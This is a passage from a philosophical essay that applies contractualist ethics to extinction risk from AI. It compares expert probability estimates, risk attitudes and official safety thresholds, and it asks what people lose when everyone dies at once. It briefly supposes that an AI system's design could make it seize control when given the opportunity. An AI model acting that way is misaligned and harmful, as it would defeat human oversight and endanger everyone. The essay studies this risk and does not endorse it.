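People who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the result by volunteering in large numbers, but it also makes the result harder to treat as expert opinion. AI Impacts describes the answers as rough estimates and argues that they are still worth having, since every policy on AI relies on some guess about the future.

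We can't work out the probability of extinction from experts' policy preferences alone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view because they put the risk of extinction at 1%, because they put it at 50%, or because they worry about jobs.

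Perhaps the estimate of the person at risk should count. If an act has to be justifiable to her, the justification may need to make sense given what she believes, and people who care most about consent might favour this standard. But it would give enormous influence to whoever is most afraid. If one of the Americans who answered "almost certain" means 95%, her complaint is nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death, and in a pairwise comparison it could decide the matter for everyone. Someone who has never heard of the danger would have no complaint, and a company could weaken people's complaints with advertising that persuades them the risk is low.

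Scanlon's test avoids this because it is based on what people in a given position generally have reason to want, so an unsupported belief doesn't strengthen a complaint any more than an odd taste does. But people who are frightened of AI already bear the burden of fear, whether or not they are right about the danger. Their complaint about that fear doesn't need to be discounted for probability, though living with fear is a much smaller burden than dying.

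### A danger that the design has already settled

Steuwer would discount complaints only for objective chance. Suppose a company has finished training an AI system and thinks there is a 5% chance that the system will kill everyone. That figure may reflect only the company's ignorance. Perhaps the system's design already ensures that it will seize control when it gets the opportunity, or ensures that it never will. The objective chance of extinction is then close to 1 or close to 0, and nobody knows which. Steuwer counts an outcome of an act as possible only if it shares the actual world's history up to the moment of acting, and the system's design is part of that history.

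In Dust, one Californian certainly has the fatal gene, so someone has a full-strength complaint, though we don't know who. In the AI case, either all eight billion people have a full-strength complaint or none does. If the company has to act on the true chance, it cannot tell whether the release is permissible. Treating a possible complaint as certain would make it impermissible to drive any car whose brakes might already be faulty. The sensible course is to multiply the strength of the full complaint by the probability that it exists. This gives each person a complaint 5% as strong as one against certain death, the same result as on Frick's view.

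Objective chance therefore gives the company no separate guidance when it has to decide. It does affect how people judge the decision later, but it seems to give the wrong answer there. On that view, if the design was harmless all along, nobody ever had a complaint, however reckless the release looked at the time. Nobody would have had a complaint about the 1945 nuclear test either, since the atmosphere could never have ignited.

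Some of the danger from AI may still be a matter of chance. Before training, a system's aims may depend on choices its developers have yet to make. After release, the risk that someone will use it to build a biological weapon depends on what people decide to do. But if training settles the system's aims, everyone's complaint might change from 5% of full strength to either full strength or nothing on the day training ends, even though nobody has learned anything new. It is hard to see why that day should matter so much to what people can justify to one another.

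### Acting on a range of estimates

The evidence standard looks the most defensible, and it can incorporate the others. Expert forecasts are part of the evidence, as is anything known about a system's design. But a contractualist who adopts this standard still has to decide what to do when the evidence is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

A company cannot treat the risk as zero because nobody can measure it. Suppose its managers are 95% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but think there is a 5% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 50%. The probability on which they should act is:

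0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

That is 26 times the estimate they favour, and nearly all of it comes from the view they think is unlikely. So a manager who is confident that the risk is small may still have to take it seriously.

Averaging people's estimates gives extreme views a lot of influence. If ninety-nine people put the risk at zero and one agrees with Yampolskiy that extinction is nearly certain, the average is about 1%. A contractualist who used that average would let one person's guess give everyone alive a serious complaint. Contractualists should therefore weight each estimate by the reasons behind it. A company then cannot dilute a well-argued warning by finding more people who disagree.

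Many people are especially wary of risks whose probability is unknown, which economists call ambiguity aversion. They would prefer a known 5% chance of a loss to a chance that might be anywhere between 0% and 10%, even if the average is the same. In its most cautious form, ambiguity aversion means using the highest probability that the evidence allows. If that is 90%, almost any AI development is impermissible.

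But the benefits of AI are uncertain too. Victor, the patient who will die within a year, does not know how likely AI is to cure him. If other people may use the highest credible estimate of the danger, he can ask to use the highest credible estimate of his chance of a cure. Applying the rule to both sides makes both complaints stronger, so it does not automatically favour caution about AI.

### How cautious to be

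People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about whether to take a risk. Bostrom allowed for this by making each extra year of life worth less than the last. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses another kind of caution, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. On her theory, a cautious person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. For a gamble with two possible outcomes:

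value of the gamble = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected well-being. If r(q) = q², a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 25%, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant.

Many people's choices fit this pattern. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money itself makes both choices maximise expected value, but a risk-avoidant person can make both without being inconsistent.

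Risk avoidance can change a contractualist's verdict on AI. In the earlier example with a 30% risk of extinction and a 20-year gain, Maya, who had 60 years left, lost 4 expected years and Ruth, who had nine, gained 11.3, so the ex ante contractualist launched. If both are risk-avoidant and r(q) = q², the 70% chance of success gets a weight of 49%. The launch is then worth 39.2 years to Maya and 14.2 to Ruth, so Maya loses 20.8 and Ruth gains 5.2. Maya now has the stronger complaint, so the contractualist does not launch. But if success brings 1,400 years of life, the launch is worth 686 years to each of them, and both still favour it over never launching.

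Buchak thinks that when we choose for somebody else, we should follow that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If we don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, she thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Her reason is that nobody affected could then reasonably reject the choice as too risky, which is close to Scanlon's test.

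Buchak suggests that a reasonably cautious person cares at most about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The function r(q) = q^2.6 roughly matches this limit. Under this function, a 5% risk of death grounds a complaint about 12% as strong as one against certain death, and a one-in-a-million risk is treated as 2.6 in a million. This degree of caution therefore cannot turn a tiny risk into a serious complaint. It also makes less difference than the choice of experts, since the two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed by a factor of eight.

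Because everyone shares the risk of extinction, a company cannot give bold people more of it and cautious people less. In a pairwise comparison, the most cautious reasonable person would often have the strongest complaint against a launch. Using the population's average attitude to risk would reduce that person's influence. But a cautious person could object that her complaint is weaker only because many other people are bold, and the individualist restriction was supposed to stop numbers from mattering in that way. A contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test already relies on what people generally have reason to want. That would support a common standard of caution, though not necessarily the average one.

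Mogensen shows that respecting the attitudes of a whole group can also conflict with maximising its total well-being. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a well-being of 5 and the risk function r(q) = q². A coin toss would leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0. The total would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so someone who adds up well-being within each outcome would toss it. But each person values the toss at only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both would rather keep their 5. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes means starting from each person's own prospects, as ex ante contractualists already do.

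In the extinction case, this conflict disappears if everyone has the same attitude to risk and would be better off if the launch succeeded. Everyone then does well or badly together, so the total is the same whether we allow for caution before or after adding up well-being.

Richard Pettigrew argues that risk avoidance could push utilitarians towards preferring extinction, because humanity's long future might go terribly wrong. Mogensen objects that no known method of combining people's prospects both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when our choices affect who will exist. An ex ante contractualist who considers only people already alive does not need such a method. For almost all of them, dying in the catastrophe is the worse outcome, so the more cautious they are, the stronger their complaint against the risk.

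## Official thresholds for negligible risk and estimates for AI

People who agree on the size of a risk must still decide whether it is small enough to ignore. Regulators of factories, reactors and rockets use two kinds of figure when they judge risks. A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a regulator treats a risk as too small to need action. A limit of tolerable risk is a much higher probability, above which the regulator will normally forbid the activity. Between the two, the regulator's decision depends on the activity's benefits and the cost of reducing the risk, so a risk far above the de minimis threshold can still be permissible.

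### What the regulators' figures are

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE)'s *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It treats a risk below one in a million a year as "broadly acceptable". The average person's background risk of death averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million hardly changes it. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

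Companies must keep risks between these two levels as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Even below one in a million, they must still take reasonably practicable precautions, so this level is not a pure de minimis threshold.

McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to stop requiring nuclear plants and hospitals to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The dose limits would stay the same, and sites would have to take more precautions as exposure approached them. A contractualist has a reason to keep the general duty to reduce exposure, because someone who lives near a reactor can object to a risk below the limit if removing it would burden everyone else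 less than the risk burdens her.

For contaminated land, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a range of extra lifetime cancer risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. EPA (2015) generally calls for action when the risk is above 1 in 10,000. Below that, action is generally unnecessary unless the site breaks a standard for a particular chemical or causes other harm to people or the environment.

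The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the two goals that the commission adopted in 1986, which compare the risk from a reactor with the other risks people run. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the 1980s, these goals came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

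The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety criteria* sets two limits on the risk to the public from each rocket launch. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty, and the expected number of casualties among the whole public may not exceed 0.0001. A hundred people who each faced the maximum individual risk would be enough to reach the second limit.

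### Converting the estimates for AI

Some of these figures are yearly and others cover a lifetime, while estimates for AI usually run to the end of the century or beyond. If a total risk P is spread evenly over T years, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) ≈ P/T

The median estimate of extinction risk was close to 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and close to 0.4% among superforecasters. Spread over 75 years, these risks are about 7 in 10,000 and 5 in 100,000 a year, respectively.

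| Official figure | Risk to one person | 5% over 75 years | 0.4% over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 7 times the limit | About half the limit |
| UK broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | About 700 times | About 50 times |
| US upper figure for contaminated land | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 500 times | 40 times |
| US goal for deaths in reactor accidents | About 1 in 2 million a year | About 1,400 times | About 100 times |

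At 5%, the risk from AI is above every figure in the table. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, it is not above the UK limit for tolerable risk, so a regulator who applied that limit could permit AI development if the benefits were good enough and developers had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. But 0.4% is still at least 40 times every other figure, so a developer who accepts that estimate cannot use these thresholds to call the risk negligible.

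The result for the UK limit also depends on spreading the risk over 75 years. If the whole 0.4% fell within the next decade, the risk would be about 4 in 10,000 a year, four times the limit. An ex ante contractualist can avoid this problem by comparing total risks. Someone who lived at the UK limit for 75 years would run a total risk of about 0.75%, and 0.4% is less than that however it is spread over time, although people who die earlier lose more years.

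Official limits usually apply to one plant or one launch, not a whole industry. The average worldwide risk of dying in road traffic, about 1 in 7,000 a year, also exceeds the UK limit for the public. The launch rules may be a better model for a single AI release. If a thousand releases shared a 5% risk equally, each would expose every person to a risk 50 times the individual limit for a launch. If they shared a 0.4% risk, the risk from each would still be four times the limit.

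### Risks that nobody has measured

HSE could check its figures against accident records. Between 1994 and 1999, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. The NRC left the risks of sabotage and theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring them, and it tried to keep them very low by other means. Some of the danger from AI also comes from possible deliberate misuse, and the reactor goals give no guidance on that.

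Regulators can still act on risks they can't measure. HSE constructs credible accident scenarios and demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible. It also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none.

Biologists took a similar approach in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared creating new diseases. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, they observed a moratorium on some experiments, held a conference in 1975, and then allowed most of the work under strict guidelines. Paul Berg, who had led the committee that asked for the moratorium, later recalled that its members expected little or no danger but "nobody could say zero risk". The biologists relaxed many of the rules as experience showed that the work was mostly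 safe. AI developers could learn from experience this way only if there were warning signs before a dangerous system caused a catastrophe.

Developers have also used thresholds based on a model's abilities. As Häggström explains, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated each model's abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The ratings ran from Low to Critical, and the highest of the four determined what the company could do with the model. Such a rating can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but comparing it with a threshold of one in a million also requires an estimate of how likely a model with those abilities is to cause a catastrophe.

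The benefits of AI are uncertain too, and could range from better software to centuries of extra life. HSE sets its public limit for risks imposed "in the wider interest of society", and its examples of benefits, such as jobs and electricity, are familiar. A limit based on familiar benefits could be too loose or too strict for AI.

### When everyone could die at once

The comparison so far has ignored how many people might die at once. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site. It considers such an accident intolerable if the chance of it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

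Taken literally, this limit of 1 in 5,000 a year covers any event that kills at least 50 people, so it would permit a 0.4% risk of extinction, which is equivalent to 5 in 100,000 a year, or about a quarter of the limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles. On that assumption, the permitted frequency for eight billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant anyone to use the limit this way, and warned that it might not be suitable even for a burst dam.

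The launch rules show the same gap between individual and collective limits. If a launch could kill everyone on Earth, the individual limit would allow a risk of one in a million. With a population of eight billion, the collective limit of 0.0001 expected casualties would allow a risk of only about 1 in 80 trillion, which is 80 million times stricter.

An ex ante contractualist can accept the individual limit but not this use of the collective one, because that use adds up risks across people. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a launch gives each of a city's eight million people a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. The FAA would forbid the launch because the expected number of casualties would be eight, even though each person's risk would be within the individual limit.

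Some regulators have considered giving large accidents more weight than is proportional to the number of deaths. In 1980, an advisory committee to the NRC proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that a thousand deaths at once would count as about 4,000. The NRC's 1986 goals did not include this. HSE also came to prefer the plain average number of deaths, after researchers questioned the extra weighting.

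### Limits proposed for extinction

A few scientists have suggested limits for extinction itself. The oldest concerns the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the laboratories that worked on the bomb. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was impossible. AI Impacts thinks Buck probably reported the limit correctly, since Compton never disputed her account.

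Buck also reported that Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton evidently considered three in a million a very strict limit. By the time of the test in July 1945, Germany had surrendered, so defeating the Nazis could no longer justify even that risk.

In 1999, some people worried that a new particle collider in New York State might destroy the planet. One group of physicists argued that the chance was at most two in 100 million and called this a "safe and stringent" bound. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, pointed out that this risk amounts to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed limiting the risk to one in a quadrillion a year, or far less if future generations count.

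Ex ante contractualists would also treat Kent's two cases alike, since each person's risk is two in 100 million in both, but they can draw the opposite conclusion. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth 20 cents to each person, so both projects would be permissible if they brought each person a benefit worth slightly more than that.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit of one in 100 million for the risk of extinction from AI. Even if developers took that much risk every year for 75 years, the total risk would be below one in a million. Aaronson's limit of 2% is two million times as high as Russell's. According to AI Impacts, Aaronson would accept a 2% risk if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. Häggström reports that Aaronson also gives the reason that AI might save people from other threats to their existence.

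| Limit | Proposed by | Average deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Aaronson | 160 million |
| 3 in a million | Compton, as Buck recalled | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell | 80 |
| 1 in a quadrillion a year | Kent | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 years |

The 0.4% estimate is within Aaronson's limit but more than a thousand times Compton's. The 5% estimate is above all of them.

A contractualist can use Aaronson's point about other threats, because a complaint depends on the net change in each person's risk. If AI added 2 percentage points to everyone's risk of death but cut their risk of death from pandemics and war by 2 points, nobody would be in more danger overall. The limits that Russell and Kent propose are harder for a contractualist to defend, at least as outright bans, since avoiding a one-in-100-million risk is worth only ten cents to each person.

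### Whether contractualists can have a cut-off

A complaint against a risk gets weaker as the risk gets smaller, but it never disappears. An act that benefits nobody is wrong even if it imposes only a one-in-a-billion risk. Any de minimis threshold must therefore come from a principle that people have reason to accept because of the burdens it spares them.

Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a $1 million inspection would remove the risk. The inspection is worth $10 to each neighbour. If the factory's million customers pay for it, each loses $1, so pairwise comparison requires the inspection. But a principle that required it here would require it at every similar factory. People would pay for inspections at the many factories they buy from, but would be safer only because of inspections at the few near their homes. On average, they would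 spend $100 for every dollar's worth of safety. If the costs and risks were spread fairly evenly, everyone would have reason to prefer a principle that ignored risks this small.

The same reasoning gives a much lower threshold for AI. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion and would remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If everyone on Earth shared the cost, each would pay 12.5 cents for a reduction in risk worth $10. The test would be worth its price to each person as long as the risk it removed was at least about 1 in 80 million, which is close to Russell's figure. The size of the population matters only because it spreads the cost. This reasoning supports a duty to remove small risks when that is cheap, but not a ban on AI when no such test exists.

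An upper limit that applies whatever the benefits needs a different defence. HSE classes such limits as based on equity, because they start from the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Although this resembles contractualism, a contractualist also has to consider who would lose by the limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would forbid a launch that offered the pensioner Ruth her only chance of a much longer life, even if her complaint against waiting were the strongest anyone had. The best contractualist argument for an upper limit is that the companies that want to launch also supply many of the estimates of the benefits. If people cannot check those estimates, they have reason to want a limit that a company can't escape by promising greater benefits.

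## What people lose in extinction besides their own lives

An ex ante contractualist cannot add eight billion other deaths to one person's complaint about extinction. But someone who dies along with everyone else may lose more than someone who dies while others survive, because their children die too and nobody is left to carry on their work. That extra loss would be their own, so it could strengthen their complaint.

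Suppose Leila and Sam are both 40, and each has two young children. Leila's employer exposes her, and nobody else, to a 2% risk of death. Separately, an AI company exposes Sam to a 2% risk of dying along with everyone else. If Sam stands to lose twice as much as Leila, his complaint is as strong as one against a 4% risk that only he dies.

### Losses that belong to someone

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, considers four reasons why it could be wrong to cause or allow human extinction. Extinction would stop a vast number of people from living. It would end the only intelligent life we know of, along with its civilisation and knowledge. It could bring pain and early death to the people alive at the time. It could also harm them psychologically, for example if they despaired or felt that their work had lost its point.

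On her view, only harms to living people give anyone a complaint. If everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, humanity could die out without anyone doing wrong. Leila could suffer pain and early death as easily as Sam could, so his complaint is stronger than hers only if extinction harms him in some further way, through his plans or the people he loves.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, examine Finneron-Burns's reasons for excluding people who never come to exist. She argues that to wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account, and that someone who is never created cannot bear a burden. She does not consider existence an interest, since a person must exist to have interests. She also worries that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, because even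 everyday choices affect who is conceived.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that existence can matter to a person because of the life it brings. It would be bad for someone to come into existence with a life of constant agony, and for their sake we should avoid creating them. They borrow Derek Parfit's idea that a life can be good for the person who lives it without being better for them than never existing. If we don't create someone who would have a good life, we impose no burden but fail to provide a benefit, and they think a contractualist could count that failure as a ground for rejecting a principle. A contractualist could give these claims less weight than the claims of people who already exist, so that they don't dominate.

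The example of agony helps less than it seems to, because if we create the suffering person, somebody exists who can complain, whereas nobody does if we fail to create a happy person. Beard and Kaczmarek would consider the interests that the happy person has in the outcome where they exist. That view is consistent, but it means owing a justification to people who never exist, which is hard to square with Scanlon's idea of a relationship between people. They think contractualism leaves its supporters free to accept or reject such claims.

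Accepting claims from possible future people would change the verdict on AI very little, because the individualist restriction forbids adding up the claims of trillions of them. Each claim would be no stronger than a living newborn's, and ex ante it would be far weaker, since any particular future person is so unlikely to be born.

People who have already died are harder to exclude, since Finneron-Burns accepts that we can wrong someone who once existed. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend what they call the Unfinished Business Account. On this account, if someone made a great sacrifice they were not obliged to make, reasonably expecting it to let others achieve a greater good, we wrong them by failing to promote that good. Finneron-Burns doubts that this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. Even if it does, a dead soldier's complaint that her sacrifice came to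 nothing is surely weaker than a living person's complaint about being killed, so it would not be the strongest complaint against an AI project.

### Work that other people have to finish

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them early and horribly. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the key difference seems to be whether other people outlive them, and asks why that matters. Scheffler (2012) offers one answer in *The Afterlife*, using "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

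Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Hardly anyone would be indifferent to this, although it would not shorten their own life. He thinks many people would also lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers might stop, because a cure could be decades away and even an immediate one would not help people for long. Much political reform and building work would seem pointless for similar reasons, and fewer people would want children. Ordinarily, a researcher carries on even though she expects to die before anyone finds a cure. The death of everyone else would make her work pointless in a way that her own death does not.

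The asteroid would also kill the people we love, which could explain most of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this world, but James describes it as full of apathy and despair, where even music and food give little pleasure. Scheffler does not rely on every detail of the novel, but his afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them.

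From this he concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats that as an emergency, whereas the end of new births would seem a catastrophe.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, calls this reasoning fallacious. In James's world, everyone alive will die and nobody will replace them, and it may be the combination that makes this a catastrophe. Hiller compares this to a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples would hardly matter, and then losing the oranges would be fatal, but that doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples. If the traveller had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed just as precious.

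This is a good objection to Scheffler's ranking, but it does not count against Sam. Sam and Leila both stand to lose their lives, and the difference is whether anyone else lives on. In Hiller's terms, Leila may lose the apples, while Sam may lose all the fruit. If the survival of others partly makes up for one's own death, their survival is worth most to someone about to die.

How much this loss matters is less clear. The people in Scheffler's scenarios know for certain that the end is coming and live with that knowledge for years, whereas Sam faces a 2% risk. A cancer researcher who is 98% confident that humanity will survive has almost as much reason to go to work as before. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to despair. Sam's work would still come to nothing, and Scheffler thinks this can matter to Sam even if he never finds out, because people care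 about more than their own experiences. A contractualist can agree, since Sam had reason to want his work to succeed. But this loss occurs only if the catastrophe happens, so an ex ante contractualist has to discount it, like Sam's death, by the probability of the catastrophe.

People who believe that extinction is very likely may bear a burden now, such as giving up a career or deciding not to have a child. Like the fear of AI, this burden does not need to be discounted for improbability, but the company's responsibility for it depends on whether the company has given them good reason to be pessimistic.

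### Humanity's survival as a value in itself

Frick, who defended the ex ante view with his vaccine cases, gives a different explanation of why extinction matters in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science. He agrees with Finneron-Burns that the happiness of people who would never exist is not the reason. We can cherish something without wanting more of it, so Frick can say that humanity should last a long time without saying that there should be as many people as possible.

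Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, objects that people are not like the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without building another one. Humanity is more like a forest, where trees die and somebody has to plant new ones. If Frick means that individual humans have value, we could respect that value without creating more of them, and so let humanity go extinct. But he can say that the value belongs to humanity as a whole. Replacing the people who die sustains humanity without enlarging it, as replanting does for a forest, and that seems to be all he needs.

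The personal-reasons restriction prevents Sam from objecting to extinction just because something valuable would disappear. Beard and Kaczmarek so describe Frick as keeping the individualist restriction but undermining the personal-reasons restriction. Scanlon does let such value count indirectly, because a person can object to a principle that stops them from responding properly to what they have reason to value. Someone who has spent thirty years teaching an endangered language could object that extinction would destroy what she was trying to pass on. Her complaint would be only as strong as the loss to her, however valuable the language is.

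Frick can also treat humanity's value as a moral reason outside contractualism, as he did with the greater loss of life when a thousand miners were in danger. He would then have to say how to compare that value with other things, and how much to discount a tiny chance of losing it.

What humanity's value consists in also matters for AI. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would count new kinds of moral agent as part of it. On such a definition, conscious AI systems that replaced us and went on making art and discoveries might preserve humanity's value. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than people, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

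She rejects this and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that the bodies matter because we care who writes the symphonies, even though it may make no difference to the universe. A contractualist can use this reason more easily than Frick's, because it concerns what people are attached to. But its force depends on how strong the attachment is. Sam's main objection to being killed and replaced would surely still be that he and his children would be dead.

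### A parent's complaint about their children

Sam's children have complaints of their own, probably stronger than his, because they have more years to lose. Whether Sam can also object to losing his children is a separate question. Most parents would say that the death of a child is among the worst things that could happen to them, and it would be odd if a theory based on what people have reason to want ignored this.

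There has to be some limit, however, because if people could add to their own complaint the full loss of everyone they cared about, a person who loved all of humanity would have a complaint containing eight billion deaths. One kind-hearted person could also complain on behalf of a million people with headaches, so small harms to many people could again be added together. A contractualist can avoid this by counting only the reasons a parent or friend generally has to mind losing someone, and by measuring the loss to them rather than to the person who dies. It is hard to say exactly how large that loss is, but it doesn't grow with the population.

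Suppose that, for both Sam and Leila, a child's death would be as bad as their own. In the catastrophe, Sam would lose his own life and his two children, a loss equivalent to three lives. If Leila dies, her two children survive but lose their mother. Suppose that, for each child, this matters to her a tenth as much as the child's death would. Her loss is then equivalent to 1.2 lives, and Sam's is 2.5 times as great. His complaint about a 2% risk of the catastrophe is therefore as strong as her complaint would be about a 5% risk of dying while her children survive.

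Most of this difference comes from the danger to Sam's children, who could be in just as much danger without any risk of extinction. The next table adds a case where everyone runs a separate 2% risk, about the average lifetime risk from traffic. It shows what each kind of risk means for a parent with two children.

| | Only the parent is at risk | Everyone runs a separate risk | Everyone lives or dies together |
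|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's risk of death | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of deaths in the family | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Chance that the parent survives but a child dies | None | 3.9% | None |
| Chance that all three die | None | 8 in a million | 2% |

The expected number of deaths in a family is the same whether its members face a 2% risk separately or together. So concern for one's children makes a 2% extinction risk worse than a risk to oneself alone, but not obviously worse than a 2% risk from traffic or pollution, which also threatens the children. Anyone who triples Sam's complaint because of his children should also triple the complaint of a father whose family faces such a risk from traffic.

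### Grief and being survived

Dying together may be better in one respect, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to grieve. With separate risks, a parent has a 3.9% chance of outliving a child. Scheffler observes that few people hope to outlive all their friends and family, partly because dying first would spare them the grief. For a parent who dreads burying a child more than anything else, this counts in favour of the shared risk.

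This point is weaker in the comparison with Leila. Her children have a 2% chance of grieving for her, whereas Sam's have a 2% chance of dying, and almost any child is better off grieving than dying. Scheffler also thinks people find comfort in the prospect that others who cared about them will live on, which makes the future seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. People who face separate risks almost never lose this comfort completely, because a relative or friend will nearly always survive.

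The same is true of culture. Scheffler says that people join traditions partly to preserve what they value beyond their own lifetimes, and many care about the survival of a nation or community whose members they mostly don't know. Extinction would end all languages, religions and science. This loss most clearly distinguishes the risk of extinction from a diffuse risk of the same size, such as traffic or pollution, which kills people without ending their culture.

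But a disaster does not have to kill everyone to have that effect. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would then be over, even though the species had not died out. It would make little difference to Sam, who would die along with everyone he knows, that two strangers survived. If a language is spoken in only one valley, a flood there could destroy nearly as much of what its speakers care about as human extinction would.

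### People who care less, and people who want AI sooner

Scheffler does not claim that everyone shares these attitudes, and the narrator of James's novel says that some people escape the despair through lack of imagination or sheer egotism. Hiller thinks philosophers should ask social scientists how much people care about posterity, and points out that present greenhouse gas emissions do not suggest great concern. Part of the breakdown in the novel also has a selfish cause, since people hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. The philosopher Susan Wolf has argued that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their lives.

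In a pairwise comparison, one person's indifference to posterity does not weaken the complaints of people who care about it. If only a few people cared, though, their concern might look like one of the odd tastes that Scanlon sets aside. Love for one's children would not be set aside this way, but a concern for the continued existence of symphonies, or of the human species as such, might be.

Bostrom holds that people's concern for others largely mirrors their own interests. If success would bring everyone 1,400 years of life, a parent who wants superintelligence for herself has reason to want it for her children too. But the interests of different generations can conflict. In the earlier example with a 30% risk and a gain of 20 years, Ruth, the pensioner, expected to gain 11.3 years, while Maya, the student, expected to lose four. If Ruth has three grandchildren of Maya's age and cares about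 their years as much as her own, the launch gives her an overall expected loss of 0.7 years. She then has no complaint against stopping AI, although a pensioner with no young relatives or friends would still have one.

Concern for children could also change what contractualists say about Victor, the dying patient. He had the strongest complaint because he would lose about 979 expected years from a year's delay, while eliminating a 30% risk would give each younger person only about 420. But a mother of two who counts her children's years as her own would gain 1,260 years from the delay, more than Victor would lose. If Victor also had two young children, his own complaint would shrink to 139 years. Counting children's years this way would let contractualists justify delaying the launch without adding up complaints across the population. It works only if a child's years count at least about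 two-thirds as much as the parent's own, and some contractualists will suspect that it amounts to adding up the family's complaints.

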